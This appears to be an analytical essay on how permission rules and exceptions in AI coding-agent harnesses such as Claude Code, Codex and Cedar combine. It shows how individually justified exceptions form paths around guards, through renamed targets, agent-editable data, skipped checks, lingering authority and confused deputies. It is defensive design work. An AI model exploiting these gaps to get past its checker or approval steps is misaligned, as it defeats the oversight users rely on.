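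The table shows what each tool would do with the developer's two `aws` rules, or their nearest equivalent, and gives the date of the documentation each answer is based on.

| Tool | Which rule wins | The agent tries to list the files | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Refused | 25 November 2026 |
| Codex | The strictest match | Refused | 26 May 2026 |
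| VS Code | `false` over `true` | Needs approval, unless the runtime has already approved it | 18 November 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | The highest priority | Depends on the two numbers | 14 August 2026 |
| OpenCode | The last match | Runs if the allow rule comes later | 26 October 2026 |
| Cedar in AgentCore | Forbid over permit | Refused | 13 April 2026 |

Tools that all check deny rules first can still order allow and confirm rules differently. The code editor Zed checks for deny, then confirm, then allow, much as Claude Code does. Docker's *Permissions* puts allow before ask, its equivalent of confirm. If a user allows every `git` command but wants to confirm each `git push`, Zed and Claude Code stop for confirmation, while Docker's agent runs the push. A developer who copied both rules from Zed or Claude Code to Docker's agent would lose the confirmation step.

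### What deny overrides protects

A little set notation shows why so many designers choose deny overrides. Let P be the set of requests that at least one allow rule matches, and D the set that at least one deny rule matches. If the system refuses everything by default, as Cedar does, then it runs exactly the requests in P that are not in D:

requests that run = P \ D

A new allow rule can enlarge P, but it can't remove anything from D. The author of a deny rule can therefore check it once and know that no allow rule will make an exception to it. Telephone features had no such guarantee, because a property that held for one feature could fail when another was added. Under last match, a deny rule's effect depends on every rule added after it.

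The order in which the system reads the rules doesn't matter either, which is useful when it merges them from several files. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's authoriser refuses by default, lets forbids override permits, and reaches the same decision in any order. These proofs are about how Cedar combines policies, so they hold whether the policies are good or bad.

Deny overrides also makes it simple to shut off tools in an emergency. In AWS's *Common policy patterns*, a single forbid policy with no conditions stops every tool call through a gateway, whatever permits exist. To do the same in Gemini CLI, an administrator has to give the deny rule a higher priority number than any other rule, and in a last-match list the deny rule has to come last.

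Claude Code relies on the same property when it opens someone else's project. It applies any deny and ask rules in the project's settings immediately, since they can only restrict the agent, but holds back any allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder. Separating a stranger's safe rules from the unsafe ones would be harder in a first-match or last-match system.

### What it costs

The difficulty starts when a prohibition is slightly too broad. The developer who denied all `aws` commands now has a good reason to let the agent list files, but in Claude Code an allow rule can't override the deny rule. The developer could replace the broad rule with a separate deny for every dangerous `aws` command, but that list would be long and would miss any command Amazon adds later. Another option is to delete the deny rule and have the harness ask a person to approve everything except the listing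 command. The protection then depends on human attention, which got worse as the requests went on in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

Either way, the developer ends up with a weaker prohibition than a broad deny rule with one exception would have given. A combining rule that protects prohibitions can thus encourage people to remove them. This is a prediction from how the settings work, and the size of the effect is unknown because none of the makers publishes figures on how often users delete or narrow a deny rule for this reason.

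The person who needs the exception may not know what is blocking it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one policy permits refunds under $100 for gold-tier customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second policy forbids every request that the first permits, so the permit never takes effect. This is shadowing again, but here it doesn't depend on the order of the rules. The refund tool would appear broken to the permit's author. An automated AWS check reports such conflicts when someone attaches the policies to a gateway.

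A partial remedy is to write the exception inside the prohibition. A Cedar forbid can have an "unless" clause, which states when the forbid doesn't apply. The clause doesn't grant permission, so the request still needs a separate permit. Claude Code has a narrower version for file paths. A deny list can block every file whose name ends in `.env` and then exempt `sample.env` on a later line that begins with an exclamation mark. The exemption works only on rules from the same source, so a project's settings can't make an exception to an organisation's prohibition. It also can't exempt a file inside a folder that a rule blocks as a whole.

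This puts the exception where anyone who reads the prohibition will see it, and only someone who can edit the prohibition can add one. But the exception can still be hard to write correctly. In another of AWS's examples, a policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition to the "unless" clause so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The policy is now longer and looks stricter, but it blocks the discount on fewer orders. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old version would have refused.

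Some designers use two layers. OpenCode's ordered rules let users write exceptions freely, while its separate policies take no exceptions from those rules. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness with a similar division:

1. It refuses any call that fails a built-in safety check.
2. In read-only mode, it refuses any tool that can change something.
3. It refuses any call that matches a deny rule for the current run.
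4. It goes through the host application's own rules and follows the first match.
5. It does the same with the rules for the current permission mode.
6. If nothing has matched, it asks the user or runs the call, depending on the tool.

Jin and colleagues put the per-run restrictions early so that a broad allow rule can't override them. Within steps 4 and 5, a narrow allow rule placed before a broad deny rule works as an exception to it.

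Two layers seem better than either combining rule alone. A few prohibitions, such as the one on sending out a project's passwords, should have no exceptions, and the deny overrides rule suits them. Most deny rules are less precise, and whoever wrote them would have added an exception if they had thought of it. The only evidence for using two layers is the reasoning above. Jin and colleagues give no formal guarantee that their design is safe, and neither they nor OpenCode report a comparison with a single-layer system. Teams also have to decide which layer each prohibition belongs in, and a team that puts too many in the strict layer will end up deleting them again.

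### What precedence cannot settle

A deny rule wins only if it matches the request. Claude Code's shell rules match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of the command that its model usually writes, and is not a security boundary around the program. Microsoft gives a similar warning about VS Code's terminal rules. Both companies recommend using a sandbox when a restriction has to hold.

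Even perfect matching would leave a problem that Moffett and Sloman noticed in 1994. In their example, a policy says that the same person must not have authority both to enter a payment and to sign the cheque for it. One rule may permit a clerk to enter payments, and another may permit the same clerk to sign cheques. Lupu and Sloman, in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, count such a pair of permissions as a type of conflict. But no request is permitted by one rule and forbidden by the other, because both rules are permissions and they apply to different actions.

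A clerk who is allowed to enter payments and sign cheques must not do both for the same payment. Moffett and Sloman could not express this restriction as an ordinary policy. They called it a policy about policies and wrote that they did not yet know how to model such policies usefully. None of the five combining rules helps, because deny overrides has no denial to enforce and the other rules have no overlap to resolve. The system decides one request at a time, so it approves the payment when the clerk enters it and the cheque when the clerk signs it, even though the harm comes from the same clerk doing both.

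## How do exceptions that are each justified combine into a path around a guard?

A clerk who may both enter payments and sign cheques can defeat a control without breaking any rule. Two exceptions to an agent's guards can combine in the same way, and the telephone researchers' definition of interacting features describes how, with one change. Let B be a harness with its guards in place, R a requirement that the guards enforce, and E1 and E2 two exceptions. The exceptions open a path around the guard when:

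- B + E1 ⊨ R
- B + E2 ⊨ R
- B + E1 + E2 does not satisfy R.

In the telephone version, each feature had its own property, but here every line contains the same requirement, which belongs to the guard. The exceptions also have purposes, such as sparing the user some approval requests, and they may still serve those purposes when combined. A tester who checks only that each exception does its job will find nothing wrong.

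Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh (2008), in *Feature interaction: the security threat from within software systems*, retell an e-mail case of this kind. A student on holiday turns on an automatic reply. When someone writes to a group address that forwards to all the students, the automatic reply goes back to that address, which forwards it to everyone, including the absent student, whose mailbox replies again. The loop never ends, although the forwarding and automatic reply features each meet their own requirements. Nhlabatsi and colleagues conclude that a search for interactions also has to check pairs of features against a third requirement.

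In their formal framework, a feature satisfies its requirement only in an assumed context. A local justification for E1 therefore establishes only that E1 is safe in context W1, which E2 may change.

### Two exceptions in a contact list

Suppose a company gives an office agent an address book and an e-mail tool. The company wants a person to approve messages to outside addresses. At first the harness requires approval for every message, even internal ones, and for every change to the address book. The requirement R is that no message reaches an outside address unless a person has approved at least one of the steps that got it there.

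Users soon tire of approving notes to colleagues, so an administrator adds E1, which skips approval when the recipient is a contact labelled "internal". Somebody checked each contact before adding the label, and they all have company addresses. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar exemption in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, with confirmation for e-mails to external recipients but not for internal ones.

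Months later, a different administrator adds E2, which skips approval for changes to contacts. The address book keeps old versions, so anyone can undo a bad edit.

Then Marta, a sales manager, leaves the company and asks the office to use her personal address. The agent updates the address in her entry, which keeps its "internal" label. On Monday it sends the weekly sales figures to the usual recipients, including Marta. The harness finds the label and allows the message, so the figures go to someone outside the company, even though nobody attacked the system and the agent did nothing forbidden.

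| Exceptions in force | Changing Marta's address | Sending to Marta | Edit, then send | Send, then edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Needs approval | Needs approval | R holds | R holds |
| E1 only | Needs approval | Runs | R holds | R holds |
| E2 only | Runs | Needs approval | R holds | R holds |
| E1 and E2 | Runs | Runs | **R fails** | R holds |

If the agent sends the figures before it edits the entry, they go to Marta's old company address. A test that happens to use that order will pass.

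Each exception undermines the argument for the other. E1 depended on internal contacts keeping their company addresses, and E2 removed the approval step that protected those addresses. E2 depended on edits being reversible, which was a good argument while a person approved every message. But restoring Marta's old address doesn't bring back sales figures that have already been sent.

Even with E1 alone, the protection is weaker than it appears in the table. R holds because a person approves the edit, but that person sees a routine change of address and may not realise that their approval is the last check on everything the agent later sends to Marta.

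The harness can close this path by checking the address the message will actually go to. When the agent asks to send something to Marta, the harness looks up her current address and compares it with the company's domains. If the address is outside those domains, the harness asks for approval. It then gives the mail tool that same address, so a second lookup can't return a different one. Editing and then sending now requires approval, and both exceptions can stay.

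After the repair, messages to internal contacts who use outside addresses, such as some contractors, will need approval again. Messages can still leave the company without approval if a company mailbox automatically forwards them outside.

### Why reading the list is not enough

An administrator who read both exceptions side by side could still miss the problem. E1 covers messages and E2 covers contacts. No single request matches both, so a combining rule never applies. The stored address links the two exceptions, but neither mentions it.

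A reviewer who goes through the list asks what each exception lets the agent do. The risk, however, depends on which sequences of steps can run without approval. Write L(E1) for the sequences possible under E1, L(E2) for those possible under E2, and L(E1 + E2) for those possible under both. The last set includes everything in the other two, along with every sequence that uses both exceptions:

L(E1) ∪ L(E2) ⊊ L(E1 + E2)

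The difference grows quickly. Suppose the agent has ten kinds of step that never need approval, and each exception adds one more. The number of sequences of n steps that use both exceptions is:

12ⁿ − 2 × 11ⁿ + 10ⁿ

This takes all the sequences, subtracts those that leave out one exception or the other, and adds back those that leave out both, because the subtraction removes them twice. Two steps give 2 sequences that include both exceptions, edit-then-send and send-then-edit. Five steps give 26,730, or 11% of all sequences of that length, and ten steps give about 20 billion, or 32%. Most of them will be harmless, but no reviewer can read them all to find the ones that aren't.

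*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Its model has capabilities and rules, and each rule gives a new capability to anyone who already has certain others. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is every capability available after applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

Spera's counterexample needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The one rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then:

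- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

In the contact list example, u₁ is sending to internal contacts without approval, u₂ is editing contacts without approval, and f is getting a message outside without approval. The failure depends on a rule with more than one condition. If every rule had a single condition, the agent would need only one of the two capabilities to reach anything it could reach with both, so reviewing one item at a time would work.

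Spera found rules with several conditions in 42.6% of the recorded tasks from two public collections in which agents use several tools. These rules describe ordinary dependencies, such as a tool that needs the results of two earlier ones, so the figure doesn't measure how often a combination is dangerous.

Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so withdrawing an exception can never open a new path in this model. Every unsafe set contains at least one minimal unsafe set, and removing any one member of that minimal set makes it safe. In the example, the minimal unsafe set is {E1, E2}.

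Spera also appears to be mistaken in stating that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. A program can decide this quickly by running the paper's own fast algorithm for computing closures on the whole set and then once with each member left out. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow, because there may be so many. If a harm needs one exception from each of twenty pairs, there are 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, or more than a million.

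A more practical limit of the model is that someone has to write down the rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f, and an administrator who knew that rule would already know about the problem. Research on guards offers little help with this. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy.

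A reviewer can still look for assumptions that exceptions are known to break. Each of the six mechanisms below breaks a different assumption, though a single case can involve several mechanisms.

### A name that comes to refer to something else

Guards often check a name, such as a contact, a file path or a web domain. The check depends on the name still referring to the same thing when a tool uses it. That condition failed for Marta's entry. It also failed in call screening, which checked the number dialled while forwarding changed the line that rang.

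File rules have this weakness too. Joshi points out that a sandbox rule applies to paths rather than files. A rule that denies access to a path should therefore also deny renaming the path or any folder above it.

Security engineers call the general problem time-of-check to time-of-use. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in agents, using 66 tasks from an existing benchmark that each needed at least two tool calls. Labelling by hand, they found 56 tasks in which an early call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. This shows how often agents depend on things staying the same, but not how often things change between the calls.

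One defence joined the two calls into a single tool. In the benchmark's workplace-chat tasks, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The other two defences were rewording the user's request and monitoring for risky pairs of calls. With all three defences, the share of runs containing the weakness fell from 12% to 8%.

The harness has to check the address again when it sends the message. Somebody checked the address when they added the label, perhaps years earlier, and the agent changed it later in a separate, permitted step, so a shorter gap between calls wouldn't have helped Marta's company.

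### Data that the agent can change

A guard can read current data at the right moment and still be wrong if the agent wrote that data. Suppose E2 covers labels as well as addresses. While tidying the address book, the agent puts a supplier in the wrong group and labels the supplier "internal". The harness later reads the label correctly and skips approval.

Such a guard is reliable only if the agent can't change what the guard reads. An exception for harmless edits can let the agent change it. Call blocking failed in this way when forwarding replaced the caller's address. Nhlabatsi and colleagues call this kind of failure "bypass": one feature puts the system into a state where the conditions for another feature aren't met, so the second feature is still on but never acts.

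In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that for agents that handle payments, the list of approved accounts must come from the people who run the system. No part of it may come from a model's output, even while someone is drafting the policy. Otherwise, the same text that misled the model into paying the wrong account could also add that account to the list. Joshi applies the principle to saved approvals, saying that a harness should store them only in a file that the model can't write to in any mode.

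A company can easily protect a short list of accounts. It's harder to protect the files that some checks depend on, such as a project's list of required packages, because a coding agent has to edit them as part of its job. A harness that locked all of those files would stop much of the agent's work.

### A check that comes too late in the order

A harness may run its checks in sequence and stop as soon as one gives an answer. Someone who writes an exception may expect it to settle only one question, but the harness then skips the remaining checks.

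Suppose the company lets the agent send messages based on an approved template without asking the user, because a person has already read the wording. The agent still fills in the blanks, and a later check scans each message for customers' personal data. If the harness applies the template exception first and stops there, the scan never runs, even though the exception was only meant to skip asking the user.

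The template's author assumed that every message would still reach the scan. A better combining rule wouldn't help, because combining rules choose between results and the scan never returns one. In a telephone case from Zave, a feature called Quiet Time ran before the forwarding feature and turned away calls that the subscriber wanted forwarded.

Joshi's solution is for the harness to apply deny rules, protected files and limits on leaving the sandbox before any step that could approve the call. This order protects only checks that can refuse a call outright. If the scan for personal data only flags messages for human review, the designers still have to decide which exceptions should skip it.

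### A rule that outlives its setting

People write exceptions for current conditions. A user who allows a build command while the network is off may have considered only what the command does to local files. If the user later switches to a mode with network access, the exception still applies, but the command can now send data out. Call Waiting, which was designed for voice calls, had a similar problem with video.

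One condition that often changes is whether anyone is there to answer an approval request. Joshi distinguishes turns started by a person from turns started by a schedule or another agent. If a harness marks a whole chat as "watched" because a person once wrote in it, it will treat a scheduled run the next night as if someone were present. Joshi recommends deciding separately for each turn whether it is watched. In an unwatched turn, the harness should refuse anything that would need approval.

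A permission can also outlast the task it was granted for. Rashidi describes a system designed to prevent this "lingering authority" by giving the agent permissions for each subtask and withdrawing them when the subtask ends.

Withdrawing a permission works only if the agents using it stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that in long tasks, a permission change has to interrupt agents already working, because a check at the start of the task would miss it. Stopping a supervising agent may not be enough, since the agents it started can keep running.

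### A weaker check for large or slow cases

Thorough checks take time, so a designer may use a quicker check for files above a certain size. Suppose the scan for personal data reads attachments of up to 20 megabytes but checks only the file names of larger ones. This is reasonable if large attachments are rare and mostly videos.

Another exception lets the agent pack several files into one archive without asking, which is also reasonable because the scan can read archives. But if the agent packs a year of customer invoices, the archive may be too large to scan. Whoever set the size limit assumed that files above it would be rare and fairly harmless, but the archive exception lets the agent combine smaller files into one that exceeds it.

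A blocked telephone call can also be passed to a more permissive feature. In another of Zave's cases, Call Blocking stops an unwelcome caller from ringing the phone, but Voice Mail then treats the call as unanswered and lets the caller leave a message.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that a check should refuse whenever it meets an error, and found that an early version of the paper's own payment control did not. The control refused any amount above a ceiling, but it let through the special value computers use for "not a number", because testing whether that value is above the ceiling always gives "no". The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

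Refusing every attachment above a size limit would also close the gap in the scan. But then users couldn't send large, harmless files, and someone would soon ask for another exception.

### Authority passed through another component

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the best-known case of borrowed authority, which involved a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. Engineers later gave it permission to write to the compiler's own folder so that it could collect statistics there.

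That folder also held the company's billing file. A customer named the billing file as the place for the compiler to write debugging information. Because the compiler had a licence to write in the folder, the operating system allowed this, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy asks who was to blame and finds no good answer. Letting customers choose a file and collecting statistics were both useful. The code that wrote the debugging information was correct until somebody gave the compiler the licence. The compiler then had both the customer's authority and its own, with no way to specify which it was using for each file.

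The rules for opening files had the same trouble. According to Hardy, each clause that allowed more access created security problems in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. The rules eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition for agents. If P is the set of permitted pairs of users and resources, an agent acts as a confused deputy when it uses a resource t for a user u and:

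(u, t) ∉ P but (agent, t) ∈ P

For example, an employee who can't access the salary database asks an agent to list everyone's pay. The agent can access the database, and it uses its own permissions when it should use the employee's. The forwarded call got past Carol's blocking feature in a similar way, because it reached her under Bob's address.

Agents make it harder to keep authorities separate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and can vary from run to run, and that the harmful request may be text inside a document. In its main example, a user lets an agent read invoices. That agent sends a request to a payment agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and can't detect that the user authorised only reading.

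Monitoring each agent separately may not catch this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a system's safety doesn't follow from the safety of its individual agents. It also describes cases where each agent's monitor has access to only part of a dangerous computation. A monitor that read every agent's context would do better, but the agents may belong to different organisations.

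Hardy's remedy is to hand over the authority together with the name, using a token called a capability that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would get a capability for the statistics file from the company and one for the debugging file from the customer. A customer with no right to change the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

Hardy worked for Key Logic, which built an operating system on this principle, so he had an interest in recommending it. Later theoretical work supports his distinction. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and give what they describe as the first formal account of freedom from confused deputy attacks.

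Current agent toolkits leave much of the problem to developers. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three toolkits. All three control which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the user is allowed to make a call with specific values, such as the account that will receive a payment.

### Joshi's cause classes

Joshi sorts failures in harnesses into six cause classes. Three of them are especially relevant to exceptions:

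- **Two readers.** Two components read the same thing differently.
- **Unlisted path.** A tool, caller, exit or setting is missing from every list, so no rule reaches it.
- **Borrowed authority.** Something acts with rights that it did not get from the person.

The contact list is a case of two readers. The approval check takes Marta's entry to mean a colleague, while the mail tool takes it to mean an address. The other mechanisms fit less neatly:

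| Mechanism | Closest class |
|---|---|
| A name that comes to refer to something else | Two readers |
| Data that the agent can change | Borrowed authority |
| A check that comes too late in the order | Unlisted path |
| A rule that outlives its setting | Borrowed authority or "loose state" |
| A weaker check for large or slow cases | Unlisted path |
| Authority passed through another component | Borrowed authority |

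Loose state covers values that a harness keeps in several places or fails to reset, such as a permission that should have ended with its subtask. Joshi's other two classes are false statements to the model or the user, and tests that can't fail or that nobody runs. Neither opens a path around a guard by itself, but both can keep people from noticing one.

Joshi acknowledges that some of these ideas are old. "Borrowed authority" is another name for the confused deputy problem, and security researchers already call "two readers" a parser differential.

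A case's class doesn't show whether exceptions caused it. In one of Joshi's cases, a coding error made the checker parse a command differently from the shell and approve it based on that misreading. Marta's case falls in the same class but involves no coding error.

Joshi calls the classes a reading aid, not a proven taxonomy. A developer who finds one failure can use them to look for others with the same cause. But knowing the causes doesn't guarantee a sound design. When Joshi applied the paper's checklist to the harness behind the catalogue, four of the seven permission items tested did not hold, though a single counterexample was enough to fail an item.

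## How does a deployed coding agent handle its own exceptions?

Several of these mechanisms appear in Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automatic checker reviews risky tool calls instead of the user. Anthropic released the mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans in August. By November it was the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, so many people who now depend on its exceptions never chose them. Anthropic has published most of its reasons for the exceptions.

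### One task in auto mode

Anthropic describes three tiers. Claude Code takes each tool call through them in order and stops at the first one that settles it:

1. The user's own rules, together with a fixed list of built-in tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder, which run without review.
3. The checker, which reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.

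Suppose a user asks the agent to fix how a web shop displays dates. The user has an allow rule for `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests.

| The agent's tool call | What settles it | Does the checker review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project for date code | The built-in list | No |
| Edit the code that formats dates | The exception for project edits | No |
| Run `npm test` | The user's allow rule | No |
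| Install the packages the project lists | The checker, which has an exception for them | Yes |
| Change a file in Git's own folder | The checker, because that folder is protected | Yes |
| Push the fix to the project's repository | The checker, which has an exception for such pushes | Yes |

The search skips review because it can't change anything. The edit skips review because reviewing it would add a delay and a person can inspect the change later in version control. The test command skips review because the user approved it in advance.

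Each of these reasons covers only part of what a call can do. A search changes nothing, but it can bring private information into the conversation. Claude Code now asks the user the first time the agent's file tools read something outside the project folder. In background sessions and scripted runs, where nobody can answer, those reads go ahead. For unwatched turns, Joshi instead advised refusing anything that would need approval.

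An allow rule also covers only what the user approved. A sandboxed command can carry a list of the internet hosts it needs. Anthropic has the checker review every command with such a list, including those the user has allowed, reasoning that the user approved the command but not the hosts.

The checker has exceptions of its own. It compares an action with more than twenty built-in block rules, then with a list of harmless cases those rules would wrongly block, and then considers what the user asked for. In Code Mode, an optional feature, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The checker reviews the program once before it runs but doesn't review the individual calls, although deny and ask rules still apply to them.

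If the checker gives no verdict, Claude Code blocks the call. The checker can read only so much text at once, and checks that weaken above a size limit are a known class of flaw in coding agents. According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code refuses network access when a conversation exceeds the checker's limit, which is inconvenient but safe.

### Rules written for manual approval

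When Anthropic added the checker, many users already had allow rules that would have undermined it. A user tired of approval requests might have allowed every command that starts with `python`. The Python interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so this rule in effect allows anything.

The rule was already risky under manual approval, but the user was usually nearby. People use auto mode for long tasks that nobody watches, expecting the checker to review risky commands. Claude Code applies allow rules before it calls the checker, so with the old rule in force, Anthropic explains, "the classifier never sees the commands most capable of causing damage".

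Such rules were common. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters that were "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost any command. Otherwise, about a quarter of all active users did.

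*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed all commands that begin with `python`. It attributes this to the friction of approving ordinary network calls and simple scripts one at a time. One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex session without a sandbox or approval requests.

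Claude Code deals with the conflict by suspending broad rules when a session enters auto mode. Narrow rules, such as the one for `npm test`, stay in force. The settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules return when the user leaves auto mode. This respects the user's choices, but someone with a broad Python rule who switches back to manual mode, perhaps to be more careful, gets less checking because Python commands now run without the checker or an approval request.

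Claude Code can set a rule aside only if it recognises the rule as broad. In its March description, Anthropic named three kinds of broad rule: those that allow any shell command, those for interpreters, and those for package-manager commands that run scripts. Anthropic also conceded that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". By November the list included two more kinds.

One was any allow rule that lets the agent start subagents, which take over part of a job. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so the task looks as if the user had authorised it. The checker therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, and an allow rule would skip that review.

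The other addition corrected an oversight involving Monitor, a Claude Code tool that also runs its commands through the shell. Before version 2.1.236, Claude Code left allow rules for Monitor in force, so a rule that covered the whole tool let Monitor's commands run without the checker. Anyone reviewing only the rules for the main shell tool would have missed this gap.

The narrow rules that remain can also allow more than their authors expected. Anthropic warns that one may let through a destructive argument, such as an unexpected script path or option. Allowing `npm test` also lets any code in the project's test files run, and the agent can edit those files without review. The rule lets the command skip the checker, which is instructed to judge the code the agent has written as well as the command.

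A user can close this gap with a setting that suspends every shell allow rule in auto mode and sends almost all shell commands to the checker. Those commands then have to wait for a decision, even the ones the user wrote rules to speed up. Anthropic leaves the setting off by default, so commands run faster but fewer are checked.

### Project files that need protection

The exception for project edits relies on a person being able to review them later, which assumes that nothing important happens before then. This is true for most source code but not for every file in the folder. Git can run scripts, called hooks, whenever somebody saves a change to the project's history, and a shell reads its startup file each time it opens. An edit to a hook or startup file can therefore take effect before anyone reviews it. Git also doesn't record changes to its own folder, so a reviewer who reads the project's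 history won't see edits made in that folder.

Claude Code therefore keeps a list of protected files and folders to which the edit exception doesn't apply. Besides Git's folder, the list includes shell startup files, editor settings, the configuration of several package managers, and the agent's own settings. Anthropic says the list is meant to prevent "accidental corruption of repository state and Claude's own configuration". Claude Code refers a write to one of these files to the user in manual mode and to the checker in auto mode. A stricter mode for automated runs denies the write, as it does any action that would need approval. The mode that skips permission checks allows the write.

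A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a link with a harmless name can lead to a protected file. When Claude Code finds that a write would reach a protected file this way, it asks the user, even in auto mode. The harness checks where the write will end up as well as the name the agent gave, which is the same fix as looking up Marta's current address.

The protection has also gained exceptions. In September, Anthropic named one exempt location, the part of the agent's settings folder where Claude Code keeps separate working copies of a project. By November, the exemptions also covered the current session's plans, scratch space for background sessions, and the files in which agents and subagents keep notes. An agent that needed approval for every note would be tiresome to use. In sessions that the user starts in a special restricted mode, the exemptions for notes don't apply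 and the checker can't approve writes to protected files.

Settings that an agent can write to are another known class of flaw in coding agents. One defence is to protect the files. Claude Code adds a second by not reading the checker's rules from a project's settings. Because those files sit in the repository, Anthropic reasons that a stranger's project, or a program that builds it, could otherwise add its own allow rules. A project's settings also can't make a session start in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks.

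The protected list does not include a project's manifest, the file that names the packages the project requires. An agent often has to edit this file to do its job.

### The exception for declared packages

Installing a package downloads outside code and may run it. The checker normally treats that as dangerous, but makes an exception for packages the project already declares. The software developer Simon Willison published the wording in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) on the day the mode came out. The exception applied to standard commands that install from a manifest, "provided the agent has not modified the manifest in this session". It didn't cover package names the agent chose itself, because the agent might pick a lookalike or a package someone had tampered with.

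The condition about the manifest prevents two exceptions from combining. Edits to the manifest skip the checker, and the checker allows installs of packages declared in the manifest. Without the condition, an agent could add any package in an unreviewed edit and then install it. The checker can apply the condition because it receives a record of the agent's edits. But as worded, the condition covers only the current session, so a package the agent added last week counts as declared even if nobody has reviewed the addition.

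Willison objected that the condition doesn't address unpinned dependencies. Many manifests name a package without fixing its version, so an install may fetch a newer release than the one the developers tested. If somebody has taken over the package and published a malicious release, the agent will install it with the checker's approval, even if nobody has edited the manifest. Willison pointed out that this had happened that same morning to LiteLLM, a package for calling language models.

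The objection is sound, although manual approval has the same weakness. The install command looks the same after somebody compromises a package, so a careful user would probably approve it too. A lock file, which records the exact version of every package, gives better protection because it keeps a new release out until someone updates the file.

The exception was still on the default list in November, when Anthropic described it as covering packages in lock files or manifests. An organisation can now identify its internal package registry, a private source from which its developers install packages, to the checker. The checker then blocks installs that bypass this registry for a public one. This helps only organisations that identify such a registry, and only to the extent that the registry screens its packages.

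When auto mode became the default in August, Willison agreed that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he still couldn't see how any version of it would stop a malicious package whose setup instructions led an agent to run harmful code. In both posts, he preferred to limit what the agent can reach, so that less depends on the checker.

Codex's cloud version handles its exceptions by separating installation from the agent's work. According to OpenAI, a setup phase installs the project's packages with network access, and then the agent works offline unless the user turns internet access on. Secrets the user has configured, such as passwords, are available only during setup. A package that misbehaves while the agent is working therefore can't access those secrets or, by default, the network. Installation is less protected because both are available during setup.

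### Exceptions that grew during 2026

The rule about pushes shows how one exception can weaken the argument for another, even if nobody edits the other. In March, the checker blocked pushes to a repository's default branch, the main line of development, because "this bypasses pull request review". A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main line. From version 2.1.203, Claude Code allowed routine pushes to the default branch. From version 2.1.211, it allowed pushes to any branch of the repository except those whose names, such as `production`, indicate that software goes live from them. The checker still examines what a push contains and blocks one that would, for example, publish a password.

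The exception for project edits hasn't changed, and neither has the argument that a person can review them through version control. When the checker blocked pushes to the main branch, that review would usually happen before a change reached anyone else. Now it may happen after colleagues have built on the change or the company has released it.

By default, Claude Code's checker blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but whether direct pushes need review depends on the repository's settings. Teams that want review before code reaches the main branch can configure the repository to require it or add an ask rule for pushes.

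Another exception weakened one of the firmest guards. Claude Code recognises commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. In September, it required approval before running one, even in the mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic called this a "circuit breaker" against model error. By November, a user could turn this check off in that mode by setting a variable whose name includes the words "even more dangerously".

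Anthropic put unusually careful conditions on this exception. Claude Code reads the variable only from the environment in which the user starts the program, not from settings files. It also ignores the variable if the user has a deny or ask rule for the shell or file tools, if other software handles approval requests, or if another Claude Code session started this one. Most exceptions in the product apply regardless of what else the user has configured, but this one does not apply when the user has other guards that it might undermine.

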